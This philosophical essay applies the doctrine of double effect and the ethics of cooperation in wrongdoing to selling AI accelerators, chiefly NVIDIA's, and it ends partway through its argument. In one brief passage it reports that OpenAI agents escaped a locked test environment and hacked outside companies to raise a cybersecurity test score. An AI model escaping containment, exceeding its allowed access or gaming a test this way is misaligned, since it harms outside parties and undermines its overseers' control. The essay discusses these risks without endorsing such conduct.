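# The doctrine of double effect and the sale of general-purpose goods such as AI chips

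## What is double effect, and what do chip sellers sell?

The doctrine of double effect is the moral principle that a person may sometimes cause serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The doctrine grew out of Catholic moral theology. Secular philosophers now debate it too, mostly using cases from war and medicine.

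The doctrine of double effect seems at first to apply to a company that sells chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The company's chips do a great deal of ordinary good, but some may also help a customer cause a catastrophe. The company can reply that it never wanted the catastrophe. The strength of that reply depends on what the doctrine requires, what the company sells and who buys it.

### The four conditions

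Alison McIntyre's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins the doctrine's history with Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even in self-defence. Aquinas disagreed, arguing that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, not to kill the attacker, even if the attacker dies. But Aquinas also held that a man who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, however good his intention.

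Joseph Mangan gave one of the traditional formulations in 1949. A person may perform an action that he foresees will have a good effect and a bad effect, provided that four conditions hold at the same time:

1. The action is in itself good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
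4. The agent has a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Under the doctrine, an agent intends a harm if they choose it as an end or as a means to an end. A harm is merely foreseen if the agent expects it, as a possible or certain result, but does not choose it as either. The second and third conditions therefore overlap, since anyone who uses a harm as a means also intends it. Distinguishing means from side effects is difficult, and philosophers have proposed several tests for it.

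Writers usually take the fourth condition, proportionality, to require that the good be large enough to offset the harm. Peter Cataldo, whom McIntyre cites, finds a broader test in the Catholic tradition, with five considerations: how bad the effect is, how much it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the obligation is to prevent it. A remote and unlikely harm is therefore easier to justify than a close and certain one. McIntyre adds that any plausible version requires agents to minimize the foreseen harm and look for less harmful alternatives.

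The usual illustration is a pair of wartime bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Suppose both are equally certain to kill the same number of people. Defenders of the doctrine hold that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may act permissibly. The terror bomber breaks the second and third conditions because he needs the deaths to frighten the survivors, whereas the deaths do nothing to help the tactical bomber achieve his aim.

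That alone does not justify the tactical bomber's action. If he flattens a nearly empty warehouse beside a full hospital, he intends no civilian deaths but still acts wrongly, because destroying the warehouse is not important enough to justify them. McIntyre warns against misreading the doctrine as permitting any harm that is "merely foreseen". In her medical example, a doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for the pain of kidney stones cannot defend it by saying he only wanted to relieve the pain. She is also wary of the standard verdict on the tactical bomber, because international humanitarian law requires precautions, such as warning civilians, that philosophers leave out of the example.

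So a seller who shows that it does not intend a catastrophe has met one condition, or at most two. The others remain.

### Absolute and non-absolute versions

Philosophers disagree about how strong the ban on intended harm is. In traditional Catholic applications, the ban is absolute, so nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person, whatever good would come of it. In a weaker version, which can be entirely secular, a reason strong enough to justify a harm as a side effect may be too weak to justify the same harm as a means. The philosopher Warren Quinn defended a view of this kind, on which harming people by deliberately involving them in one's plans is not always wrong, but needs more offsetting benefit to be justified than harming them indirectly.

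Trolley cases show the difference. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape. Many think that a bystander may divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but may not push someone in front of it to stop it. The absolute version forbids pushing, no matter how many people it would save. Someone who holds the non-absolute version could say that saving five people doesn't justify pushing, but leave open whether saving five thousand would.

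For a chip seller, the choice between the versions matters only if the seller intends the harm. In that case, no medical breakthrough or strategic advantage could excuse the sale under the absolute version, while under the non-absolute version the seller would need a far stronger reason than usual. If the seller merely foresees the harm, both versions apply the proportionality condition.

Neither version forbids all intended harm. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life uses the injury as a means, and McIntyre considers this perfectly proper. This exception is little help to a chip seller, because the amputation benefits the person it injures, while the victims of a catastrophe would get no such benefit.

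McIntyre's examples involve pilots, doctors, soldiers and bystanders, but no merchants. Applying the doctrine to chip sales therefore extends it, and doing so requires some care about the facts of the trade.

### What an accelerator is, and who buys it

An accelerator is a chip that specialises in parallel arithmetic, which is needed to train and run AI models. The central processor of an ordinary computer works quickly through varied instructions, one after another. A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of small units that do similar sums at the same time. Engineers first wanted this for video games, where a computer has to work out the colour of millions of points on a screen many times a second. It also suits neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers that are adjusted over and over during training.

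NVIDIA, the best-known seller, gives a similar history in *Business*, the opening item of its annual report filed in February 2026. According to the company, its CUDA software opened GPUs to general computing in 2006. Six years later, AlexNet, a neural network trained on NVIDIA GPUs, won a well-known image recognition competition. Customers can now link hundreds of thousands of these chips to work as a single computer.

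According to the same filing, the buyers include all the major cloud providers, makers of AI models, businesses large and small, and public bodies. Many model makers use chips through a cloud provider rather than owning them. Some of NVIDIA's direct customers are equipment manufacturers and distributors, who pass the hardware on. The firm that designs an accelerator may therefore never deal with the people who use it.

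A general-purpose good is a product with many uses, most of them harmless, and the buyer chooses among them. There is plenty of evidence that NVIDIA's chips fit this description. NVIDIA says its computing platform supports 6,000 applications, including drug discovery, fraud detection and climate forecasting. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA's security chief lists machines that contain the company's GPUs, including CT scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar and casino machines.

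However, these lists cover the whole product range, and games consoles and data centres use different chips, even if both descend from the same design. A single data-centre accelerator can do many jobs. An order for a hundred thousand of them, to be wired together, has fewer plausible uses, so the term "general-purpose" fits the product better than it fits some orders.

NVIDIA also sells complete data-centre racks with networking and software, and it employs engineers who help its partners design and test systems before they buy. A hardware shop that sells hammers does not usually offer such help. A description of what NVIDIA sells should include this help, but whether it changes the seller's moral position is a separate question.

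### The catastrophes at issue

Three kinds of catastrophe matter here. In deliberate misuse, someone uses an AI model to do enormous damage, for instance by designing a pathogen or disabling a power grid. In loss of control, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, who can no longer correct it or shut it down. In military use, a state's armed forces gain abilities from AI that make a terrible war more likely or worse.

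Politicians have criticized NVIDIA most strongly over military use of its chips. Some US lawmakers argue that its best chips can speed up China's work on weapons design and intelligence analysis, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters report. Space War's *US lawmakers say Nvidia AI tech powering China's military* quotes a post in which a congressional committee on China alleged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used NVIDIA's products, and that these "ended up supporting an AI model" in use by the Chinese military. An NVIDIA spokesperson answered that China has more than enough chips of its own for all its military needs. That answer is about how much difference NVIDIA's chips make and doesn't address what NVIDIA intends by selling them.

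The tactical bomber knows that people will die, but with these catastrophes, a chip seller foresees at most a tail risk, meaning a small probability of an extremely large harm. The doctrine can cover harms that are only possible, but the standard examples give little guidance on how to weigh them.

### NVIDIA's claim

A short statement from NVIDIA (2024), dated 15 May, comes close to a double-effect defence. The company describes its products as "general purpose platforms intended for socially beneficial purposes". It says that customers must comply with US law, including export controls and their end-use restrictions, and that it takes "appropriate action" when it discovers a breach of its terms.

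The statement does not mention double effect, and two or three sentences are too few to read a theory into, but a double-effect defence would need most of what they contain. The claim that the platforms are general-purpose supports the first condition, because selling a useful machine seems innocent in itself. The claim that their purposes are socially beneficial bears on the fourth. The word "intended" is ambiguous. A maker can intend a product for good purposes in the sense that it designed the product for them, but the second condition concerns what the seller aims at, as an end or as a means, when it agrees to a particular sale. A firm could therefore be sincere about the purpose of its product line and still have to answer for its aims in one contract.

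The company has said similar things since. In NVIDIA's sustainability report for fiscal year 2026, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, wrote that AI is a tool and that "what matters most is what we choose to build with it". This shifts the emphasis from the tool's maker to its users, although it is unclear who "we" includes.

NVIDIA's newest statement, on 17 November 2026, has a different tone. It announced a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. The committee's chairman, Harvey Jones, said that advanced chips and the emergence of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) present "unprecedented challenges for national security", and that the company has a responsibility to help address them. Jones did not say that NVIDIA's own sales might contribute to a catastrophe. Still, the company would now find it difficult to claim that it had never thought about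 grave dangers from its technology. To defend its sales under double effect, it has to accept that it foresaw such dangers and argue about the doctrine's other conditions.

### Three customers

A seller's relationship with its buyers varies from one buyer to another. Three imagined customers, who differ mostly in what the seller knows about them, make the question more concrete.

Customer A buys a few chips and is probably a university laboratory or a small firm. The seller knows nothing specific about A, perhaps because A buys through a distributor, and has no particular reason for suspicion.

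Customer B is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. B buys accelerators in very large numbers, or rents them from a cloud provider that does. B has publicly warned that models like its own could cause a catastrophe. Here the seller knows what the chips are for and has heard about the danger from B.

Customer C is a buyer in a rival state. C says it wants the chips for civilian work, and this may well be true, but the seller cannot be sure whether they will later reach that state's armed forces.

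C closely resembles real cases. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and in January 2026 it started reviewing applications to sell the H200, a powerful NVIDIA accelerator, case by case. It then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the shipments had stopped, but she did not explain why or say whether they would resume.

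Chips also travel by other routes. *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026) described the suspicion in Washington that a company called Megaspeed had helped divert NVIDIA chips to China. Procurement records found by Reuters show that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October 2026. The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001. AsiaOne reported that it bought the chips from a Chinese supplier, not from NVIDIA, for 874,700 yuan. They were for its management school, and the records do not show that any soldier used them. A seller further up the chain could easily have mistaken an order like that for one from customer A.

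## Does double effect apply when the buyer does the harm?

It isn't obvious that double effect applies to a chip seller as it does to a tactical bomber or a doctor. The bomber drops the bombs himself, but any catastrophe that follows a chip sale depends on what someone else decides to do with the hardware.

Some writers have assumed that double effect applies when the buyer does the harm. In the encyclopedia entry *Double Effect and Dual Use*, Briggle (2005) suggests using double effect to understand "dual use", the policy term for research or goods that can serve both good and bad purposes. On this reading, dual use covers anything that people intend for good but that also has foreseeable bad effects. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke examines this assumption in a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), edited by Brian Rappert and Michael Selgelid. She mainly has in mind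 life sciences research that could help someone make a biological weapon. Her chapter does not discuss chips, so applying her analysis to chip sales extends it.

### How dual-use choices differ from the standard cases

Uniacke's standard case is a driver whose brakes fail on a hill, with oncoming traffic and some children on a pedestrian crossing ahead. The driver can swerve left, but a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb there and may die. The doctrine permits the swerve because swerving is not wrong in itself, hitting the pedestrian does nothing to save the children, and more people are in danger ahead than on the left. It would not permit the same swerve to save a dog. Even when the swerve is permissible, the driver must try to warn the pedestrian, for instance by sounding the horn.

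A scientist deciding whether to publish risky research may have months and many options, while the driver has seconds to choose between two bad ones. Uniacke sets this difference aside because doctors and generals often have time to think too, and the doctrine applies to them.

Uniacke takes other differences more seriously. The driver is nearly certain to hit the pedestrian, whereas the scientist knows only that somebody might misuse the work, and often cannot say how likely this is. The driver also does the harm directly, while the scientist's paper does harm only if someone else chooses to misuse it. She concludes that dual-use choices are not typical cases of double effect, although they have much in common with them.

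The uncertainty makes a chip sale easier to justify, because a probable harm weighs less than a certain one. But a company that negotiates a contract over several months has far more opportunity to look for less harmful alternatives than a driver with no brakes, so it has less excuse for not looking.

### The driver, the hostage and the bartender

Uniacke sees no reason in principle why the doctrine cannot cover harm that another person brings about. She offers three examples.

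In a new version of the driving case, the car hits the pedestrian only because someone else jostles him into its path. In another example, the Gestapo threatens to torture or kill an innocent hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. The person refuses, foreseeing but not intending the harm to the hostage. In a third example, someone takes a job as a bartender. However careful he is, he will almost certainly one day serve a customer who then drives drunk and may kill somebody.

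None of these is quite like a dual-use choice. The driver hits the pedestrian with his own car. The person who defies the Gestapo only declines to speak, and the Gestapo alone injures the hostage. Uniacke thinks the bartender probably comes closest, because he acts, the harm is indirect, and another person brings it about. Pouring drinks also enables the customer to do wrong. Silence does not enable the Gestapo to torture anyone, since they already have the hostage and the means.

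Uniacke builds on this point about enabling. She proposes that a person is responsible for a harm that somebody else brings about if two conditions hold:

1. At the time of acting, the person can reasonably foresee that the other will bring the harm about.
2. By acting, the person provides the other with the means or the opportunity.

We can call these the foresight condition and the means condition. Together they are sufficient for responsibility, but Uniacke does not claim that they are necessary, and points out that she wrote "if" and not "only if". A seller who does not meet both may therefore still be responsible on some other ground.

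Being "responsible" for a harm here means that a person must take it seriously into account before acting, must be able to justify having contributed to it, and bears some of the blame if there is no justification or excuse. A person can be responsible in this sense without having acted wrongly. The bartender is responsible in this sense for the harm the drunk driver causes, but he may have a good defence. He also has a duty to try to prevent that harm, and Uniacke holds that this duty is stronger than anyone's general duty to stop strangers from doing wrong.

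She complains that writers on dual use concentrate on foresight and neglect the means condition. In the chip trade, the means condition is easier to establish than what the seller could foresee. When NVIDIA announced revenue of $81.6 billion for one quarter of 2026, Jensen Huang described its platform as powering every frontier and open-source model. That is sales talk, and Google, for one, trains its models on chips it designs itself. Still, NVIDIA can hardly tell investors this and also deny that its chips make a contribution.

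### What chip sellers can foresee

Some of the clearest warnings have come from the companies that buy the chips. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

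A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories saw "a real risk" that AI would improve too fast for people to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it.

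Amodei also warned about the other kinds of catastrophe at issue here in a statement that summer, which Willison (2026) quotes. He wrote of models being "misused to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks", and of authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones.

NVIDIA knows that companies like these account for much of its business. In August 2026, it told investors that demand was accelerating, with "multiple frontier labs scaling in parallel" (NVIDIA, 2026).

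The chip companies' annual reports also mention misuse. AMD, a rival of NVIDIA, told investors in February 2026 that misuse of AI by third parties, or poor practices by AMD or its customers, "could cause harm to individuals or society". NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* similarly mentions AI with "unintended consequences" and the responsible use of AI "by us or others".

These passages show that the sellers expect some misuse of AI, but not that they expect a catastrophe. Companies include them partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to list anything that might go wrong, and they present the harm as a threat to their own reputation and finances. NVIDIA's examples are matters like copyright, privacy and employment.

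Huang has denied that there is any catastrophe to foresee. In September 2026 he called predictions that AI could soon destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). He put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suggested that the AI leaders who warned of one had ulterior motives (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026).

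This defence is more serious than it may sound, because a seller who sincerely believes that a harm is impossible does not foresee it. Huang is also right that a warning is not proof, and frontier developers may benefit from telling people how powerful their products are.

But Uniacke's condition concerns what a person *can reasonably* foresee, so sincere disbelief does not settle the matter. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. This does not rule out the end of the world after 2030, or a lesser catastrophe at any time, such as an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people. Dina also reports that a few weeks earlier Huang had said AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. That advice seems to have little point if nobody could lose control.

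Huang also cannot claim that he was unaware of the warnings, because he questioned Amodei about them at the White House (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*). By early October, NVIDIA was stepping in to help prevent further breaches by AI agents (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*).

Huang's doubts are better suited to an argument about how likely a catastrophe is. A reasonable seller could think the danger is small, or that nobody knows how large it is. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, classes disruptive AI systems as "known unknowns", things we know we do not know, in contrast to weapons with a clear end use. This seems to fit the seller's position, since it does not know what will go wrong, if anything, but knows that it is selling under this uncertainty.

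### Applying the conditions to the three customers

Customer A is the unknown small buyer. Its few chips could run an existing model but not train a frontier one, so they would do little to help it cause a catastrophe. The sale does not meet the foresight condition because the seller has no reason to expect any harm from this order.

The bartender can't tell in advance which customer will be dangerous either, but he is nearly certain that one eventually will be. A company that fills thousands of small orders can likewise expect some of its chips to reach buyers who should not have them, like the two H200s that a blacklisted Chinese university bought through a local supplier. The seller is then responsible for how it handles small orders, even if it could not have known anything about A.

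Customer B, the frontier developer, clearly satisfies the means condition but, on a strict reading, fails Uniacke's foresight condition. That condition concerns harm that another person *will* bring about, and the seller can foresee only that B *might* cause a catastrophe.

But a strict reading would defeat the condition's purpose. Uniacke proposed it for dual-use choices, and she observes that people who face such choices often foresee misuse only as a possibility. It makes more sense to ask what the seller can foresee with confidence. The seller can foresee that B will use the chips to train more powerful models, and has heard from B that this is dangerous. On this reading, which goes further than Uniacke does, the seller is responsible for the risk of catastrophe that the sale adds, even if no catastrophe happens.

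The seller doesn't know what customer C, in a rival state, will do with the chips, but it knows about the export controls and the suspicions of diversion. NVIDIA warns in its annual report that reports of diverted chips may damage its business "even when unsubstantiated and untrue". But suspecting diversion in general is not the same as foreseeing that this particular buyer will pass its chips to the armed forces.

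The condition covers what the seller *can* foresee, which matters here because C may have obvious links to the armed forces that a seller would discover by asking a few questions. If the condition covered only what the seller actually knew, a company could avoid responsibility by not asking.

### Cooperation in wrongdoing

Catholic moralists worked on this problem for centuries before anyone spoke of dual use. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas says that people who make things that nobody can use without sin, such as idols, sin by making them. People who make swords and arrows do not, because others may use these for good or evil. But he adds that if people mostly use a craft's products for evil, the authorities should suppress the craft, even though it is not wrong in itself.

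The defence that a product is general-purpose is at least seven hundred years old, and it had a limit from the start. AI chips pass Aquinas's test easily because people mostly use them for harmless things. However, the test is a poor guide to tail risk, because it depends on how often people misuse a product and not on how bad the worst misuse would be. This weakness mattered less for swords, since a single sword could do only limited harm.

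Later moralists developed a more precise account of cooperation in wrongdoing, and Alphonsus Liguori gave it an influential form in the eighteenth century. Cooperation is formal when the helper shares the wrongdoer's bad intention, and formal cooperation is always wrong. Cooperation is material when the helper contributes to the wrongdoer's act without sharing the intention. Material cooperation can be permissible if the helper's own act is good or indifferent in itself and the helper has a just reason for it. The reason must be proportionate to how serious the wrong is and how closely the help contributes to it. Most of these requirements also appear in the four conditions of double effect.

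The manuals also distinguish degrees of material cooperation. Help is proximate or remote depending on how close it is to the wrongful act. It is necessary if the wrongdoer could not act without it, and replaceable if the wrongdoer could easily get it elsewhere. The closer and more necessary the help, the stronger the reason a person needs for giving it.

Suppose a shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife to a stranger. Under Liguori's rule, earning a living is reason enough for the sale, even though a few knives are used in murders. If the customer mentions that he is on his way to kill his brother, the shopkeeper may still not want the brother dead, in which case the cooperation is only material. But the help is now very close to a very serious wrong, and it is hard to imagine a reason that would justify the sale.

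The best-known ruling on such help came in 1679, when Pope Innocent XI condemned sixty-five propositions as too lax. According to one, a servant does not sin mortally if he knowingly lends his master his shoulders to climb through a window and rape a woman, or carries the ladder or opens the door for him, provided he acts out of fear of serious harm to himself. Its examples of such harm were ill-treatment, angry looks and dismissal.

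Moralists have disagreed about whether the servant's reasons were too weak or no reason could excuse such help. On either reading, the servant can't defend himself by saying that he only held a ladder or that he wanted to keep his job. This is uncomfortable for merchants, who usually sell to make money.

Most chip sales are much less serious than the servant's help. The servant knew what his master was about to do and was there when it happened. If a malicious user persuades B's model to design a pathogen, the seller's contribution is several steps removed, because B chose to train the model and then to release it. Selling bare chips through a distributor is even more remote. Selling complete data-centre racks, with engineers to help design the system, brings the seller closer to whatever the customer does.

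The seller's help is necessary only if B couldn't buy equally good accelerators from someone else. Sellers often say that a rival would make the sale anyway. In this tradition, that can mean a weaker reason is enough to justify the sale, but they still need one.

The cooperation account fits loss of control less well, because cooperation requires a wrongdoer. If B trains a model recklessly and loses control of it, the seller has helped with B's recklessness. If B takes every reasonable precaution and still loses control, there may be no wrong to cooperate in. In that case the seller has contributed to an accident, and the ordinary conditions of double effect apply to the sale itself.

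### The objection from the buyer's free choice

A seller might reject all of this by arguing that people are responsible for their own free choices. If a man buys an axe and commits murder with it, the murderer is responsible, not the shopkeeper who sold it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found this idea in both law and ordinary thinking. We do not usually say that one person caused a harm if another person's free, deliberate and informed act came between the first person's act and the harm. Huang's remark that what matters most is "what we choose to build" with AI can suggest the same view.

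If the objection succeeded, the seller would have no harm to justify and so would not need the doctrine of double effect.

Uniacke accepts that the harm is indirect and that another person brings it about, but she denies that this settles the question. Someone who foresees a harm and also supplies the means contributes strongly to it, and enabling another person's wrong is one of the effects of the supplier's own act. Holding the murderer fully to blame does not rule out blaming the ironmonger. If the murderer had explained his plan before paying for the axe, the ironmonger would be guilty too, and the murderer would be no less guilty. Hart and Honoré themselves allowed that people can be liable for giving others an opportunity to do harm, even where they did not strictly cause it.

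The Gestapo example shows that the objection is partly right. The person who refuses to betray the family gives the torturers nothing, and it seems wrong to hold them responsible for what the torturers do. A chip company that merely failed to stop a competitor's sale would be in a similar position, but a company that makes the sale itself is much closer to the bartender.

A better criticism of Uniacke is that her conditions may cover too much. Briggle observes that nearly every artefact could have foreseeable bad effects, and gives the example of someone using a pen to stab. Perhaps pen makers must answer for stabbings in Uniacke's limited sense, but they can do so easily, because pens are very useful and rarely used to kill. Asking many people for a justification does little harm when most of them have a good one. It is less clear whether sellers of advanced chips have one.

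The objection is strongest when somebody deliberately misuses the goods, because that person chooses the harm. It is much weaker for loss of control. B's staff choose to train a model, but they don't choose to lose control of it. Nobody has freely and deliberately chosen the catastrophe, so there is no such choice that could relieve the seller of responsibility.

Uniacke ends by doubting whether we need the doctrine to reach these conclusions, and her two conditions do make sense without it. The doctrine adds a possible justification, which a chip seller can appeal to because double effect can apply to harm that a buyer does. But Uniacke insists that the doctrine does not relieve anyone of responsibility for a harm they foresee. A seller who relies on it has to admit that the danger is one of the sale's effects, and then show that the sale meets the doctrine's conditions.

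## Does a chip seller intend its customers' dangerous uses?

A seller that relies on double effect has to show that it doesn't intend the harm its customers may do, and saying so is not enough. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling what a person intends from what they merely foresee. On most of these tests, a company whose revenue depends on a frontier developer's growth intends the developer's training runs but does not intend a catastrophe. It is less clear whether the company intends the things in between, such as a model's dangerous abilities and the risk of catastrophe.

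### "Why?" and "How?"

Most modern work on intention starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, separates this sense from two others. Someone who asks why a man walked out of a lecture wants his reason, perhaps that he needed coffee. Someone who asks why the lights went out wants a cause, such as a blown fuse, and someone who asks why I think the canteen is serving chips wants evidence.

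In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump. He works the pump to fill a house's tank with contaminated water, and he fills the tank to poison the people who live there. Each answer to the question "Why is he doing that?" describes his action more broadly than the one before, and he acts intentionally under all of these descriptions.

Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that the "Why?" answers come in the reverse of the order in which someone reasons from an end to the means. The poisoner starts with the aim of killing the household and works out that he can do this by filling the tank, which he can do by pumping, which he can do by moving his arm. He intends everything in this chain and merely foresees anything else he expects to happen.

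Anscombe also considered a hired man who notices that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping it. When someone asks why he is supplying poisoned water, he says he doesn't care about that; he wants his pay and is just doing his usual job. By Anscombe's criteria, he does not poison the household intentionally, but he still does something appalling. A chip seller's most natural defence is similar, and it can be true yet do little to excuse the sale.

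Ordinary judgement is not a reliable guide to what a seller intends. McIntyre discusses research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are readier to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. In his best-known experiment, a company chairman is told that a profitable programme will harm the environment, says he doesn't care about that, and starts it anyway. Most people said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment and the chairman cared just as little, most people denied that he helped it intentionally. Someone who dislikes chip sales to China might likewise see an intention in them that they would not see in a sale to a hospital. A better test would not depend on whether we approve of the sale.

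### The failure test

The failure test has its root in Anscombe's book, where she points out that a person can't claim to do something in order to bring about a result while accepting that the result won't happen if he does it. Under the test, an agent intends a harm if his plan would fail without it. Of the two wartime bombers, only the terror bomber's plan would fail without civilian deaths.

In *Morality and Consequences*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett showed that the question needs careful wording. He imagines asking each bomber whether he would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die. If we change only that belief, the terror bomber still believes that his raid will break the enemy's morale, so he flies, and so does the tactical bomber. If we also change whatever else follows from it, given each man's beliefs about cause and effect, both stay at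 home. The tactical bomber believes he can't destroy the factory without killing the neighbours, so if he believed that nobody would die, he would also believe that the factory would survive.

Bennett looks for a reading between the first, which changes too little, and the second, which changes too much. One such reading keeps everything that leads up to the deaths the same and changes only what would follow from them. On this reading, the tactical bomber still flies because the factory still burns, but the terror bomber has no reason to fly because the enemy is no longer frightened.

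To test properly whether a chip seller intends a catastrophe, we have to imagine removing only the catastrophe and its consequences, while keeping the order, the training run and the model. Otherwise, a seller might reason that without any danger of catastrophe there would be no powerful models, and so no training runs and no orders. The seller would then seem to need the catastrophe, which is absurd.

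The test must also apply only to effects of the agent's own plan. An undertaker's business would fail if people stopped dying, but he doesn't intend their deaths, because burying people does not kill them. Many other sellers likewise profit from needs and fears they did nothing to create.

Computer scientists have tried to make the test precise enough for a machine. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat an effect as a side effect if the agent could still reach the goal with everything involved in that effect removed. They admit that this definition is far from perfect. They also add an unusual condition that, if there are bad effects, the agent must wish that the situation were different and that they did not have to act. They leave this condition out of their formal version. A driver with failed brakes certainly wishes this, but a company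 that has just won a large order probably doesn't, even if it would prefer the order to be free of risk.

### A formal definition

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a more developed version. Roughly, a person intends an outcome of an action if they would not have performed the action had it made no difference to that outcome. The definition assumes that people choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value to them of the possible results, weighted by likelihood.

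The rough version goes wrong when someone has two aims and either would be reason enough to act. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and he wants both of them dead. He would have planted it even if it could kill only one of them, whichever one that was, so the rough version implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that would leave him no reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway. Here that set contains both deaths.

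Let *a* be the action and *O* the outcome in question. Let *REF(a)* be a set of alternatives to compare it with, which may contain only "do nothing". *EU* stands for expected utility. In simplified notation, the person intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if *O* belongs to some set of outcomes *O′* for which

$$EU(a)\;\le\;\max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU\big(a'\ \text{with } O' \text{ fixed as it would be under } a\big)$$

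and no smaller part of *O′* meets the same condition. In other words, if the person could get everything in *O′* without doing *a*, some alternative would be at least as good.

A second step identifies the result the person intends, which is the one with the highest expected utility for them among those they think possible. This step handles cases like that of a surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung. The surgeon intends to affect whether the patient lives, but intends the cure, not the death. When a cure is unlikely, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it is more natural to say that the surgeon "hopes" for one.

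Some invented numbers show how this works for chips. A sale brings the seller 10 units of profit now and, if the customer's training run goes well, another 20 in later orders. The sale takes effort worth 1 and adds a small chance of catastrophe, which the seller counts as an expected loss of 1. Selling is therefore worth 10 + 20 − 1 − 1 = 28, and not selling is worth 0.

Suppose the seller would receive the payment of 10 units anyway. Not selling is then worth only 10, so the seller still sells. Now suppose the training run would also go ahead anyway, bringing the later orders and the danger with it. Not selling is then worth 10 + 20 − 1 = 29, so the seller no longer has a reason to sell. The seller therefore intends both the payment and the training run. If only the danger would exist anyway, not selling is worth −1 and the seller still sells. The danger never belongs to the smallest set,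 because it gives the seller no reason to sell.

Without the later orders, the seller no longer intends the training run. Selling is worth 8 to the seller, but it would not sell if it received the payment of 10 anyway. Whether a seller intends its customer's training run can therefore depend on whether it expects the customer to come back.

### Payday loans and encrypted phones

Monge and Hsieh (2020) apply the doctrine to commerce in *Recovering the Logic of Double Effect for Business*, with payday lending as one example. A payday loan is a small, expensive loan that falls due when the borrower next gets paid. Many borrowers can't both repay it and cover their bills, so they borrow again. Monge and Hsieh argue that double effect helps explain why this business is exploitative.

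In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that about 75% of payday loan fees came from borrowers with eleven or more loans a year. If every customer repaid the first loan and never came back, a payday lender would lose most of its income. Its business depends on this cycle of debt, so the lender intends the cycle as a means and doesn't merely foresee it, even if it feels sorry for the borrowers.

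By contrast, a phone maker that encrypts its customers' messages foresees that some terrorists will use its phones to plan attacks, but does not intend them to. Its sales would hardly change if no terrorists bought its phones, because millions of other people want private messages.

Both companies know about the harm and take money from the people involved, but only the lender's profits depend on the harm. The lender needs enough borrowers to get stuck, but it doesn't need any particular borrower to, so we have to look for its intention in the business as a whole rather than in a single loan. This assumes that a company can have intentions, which is open to dispute.

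### From revenue to catastrophe

The chip seller's own chain starts with revenue. The seller gets revenue by winning an order, and it wins the order by meeting the customer's demand for computing power. If the customer is B, the frontier developer, B wants the computing power for a training run, which should produce a more capable model. The model might then contribute to a catastrophe. At each link, we can ask whether the seller's plan would fail if the chain stopped there.

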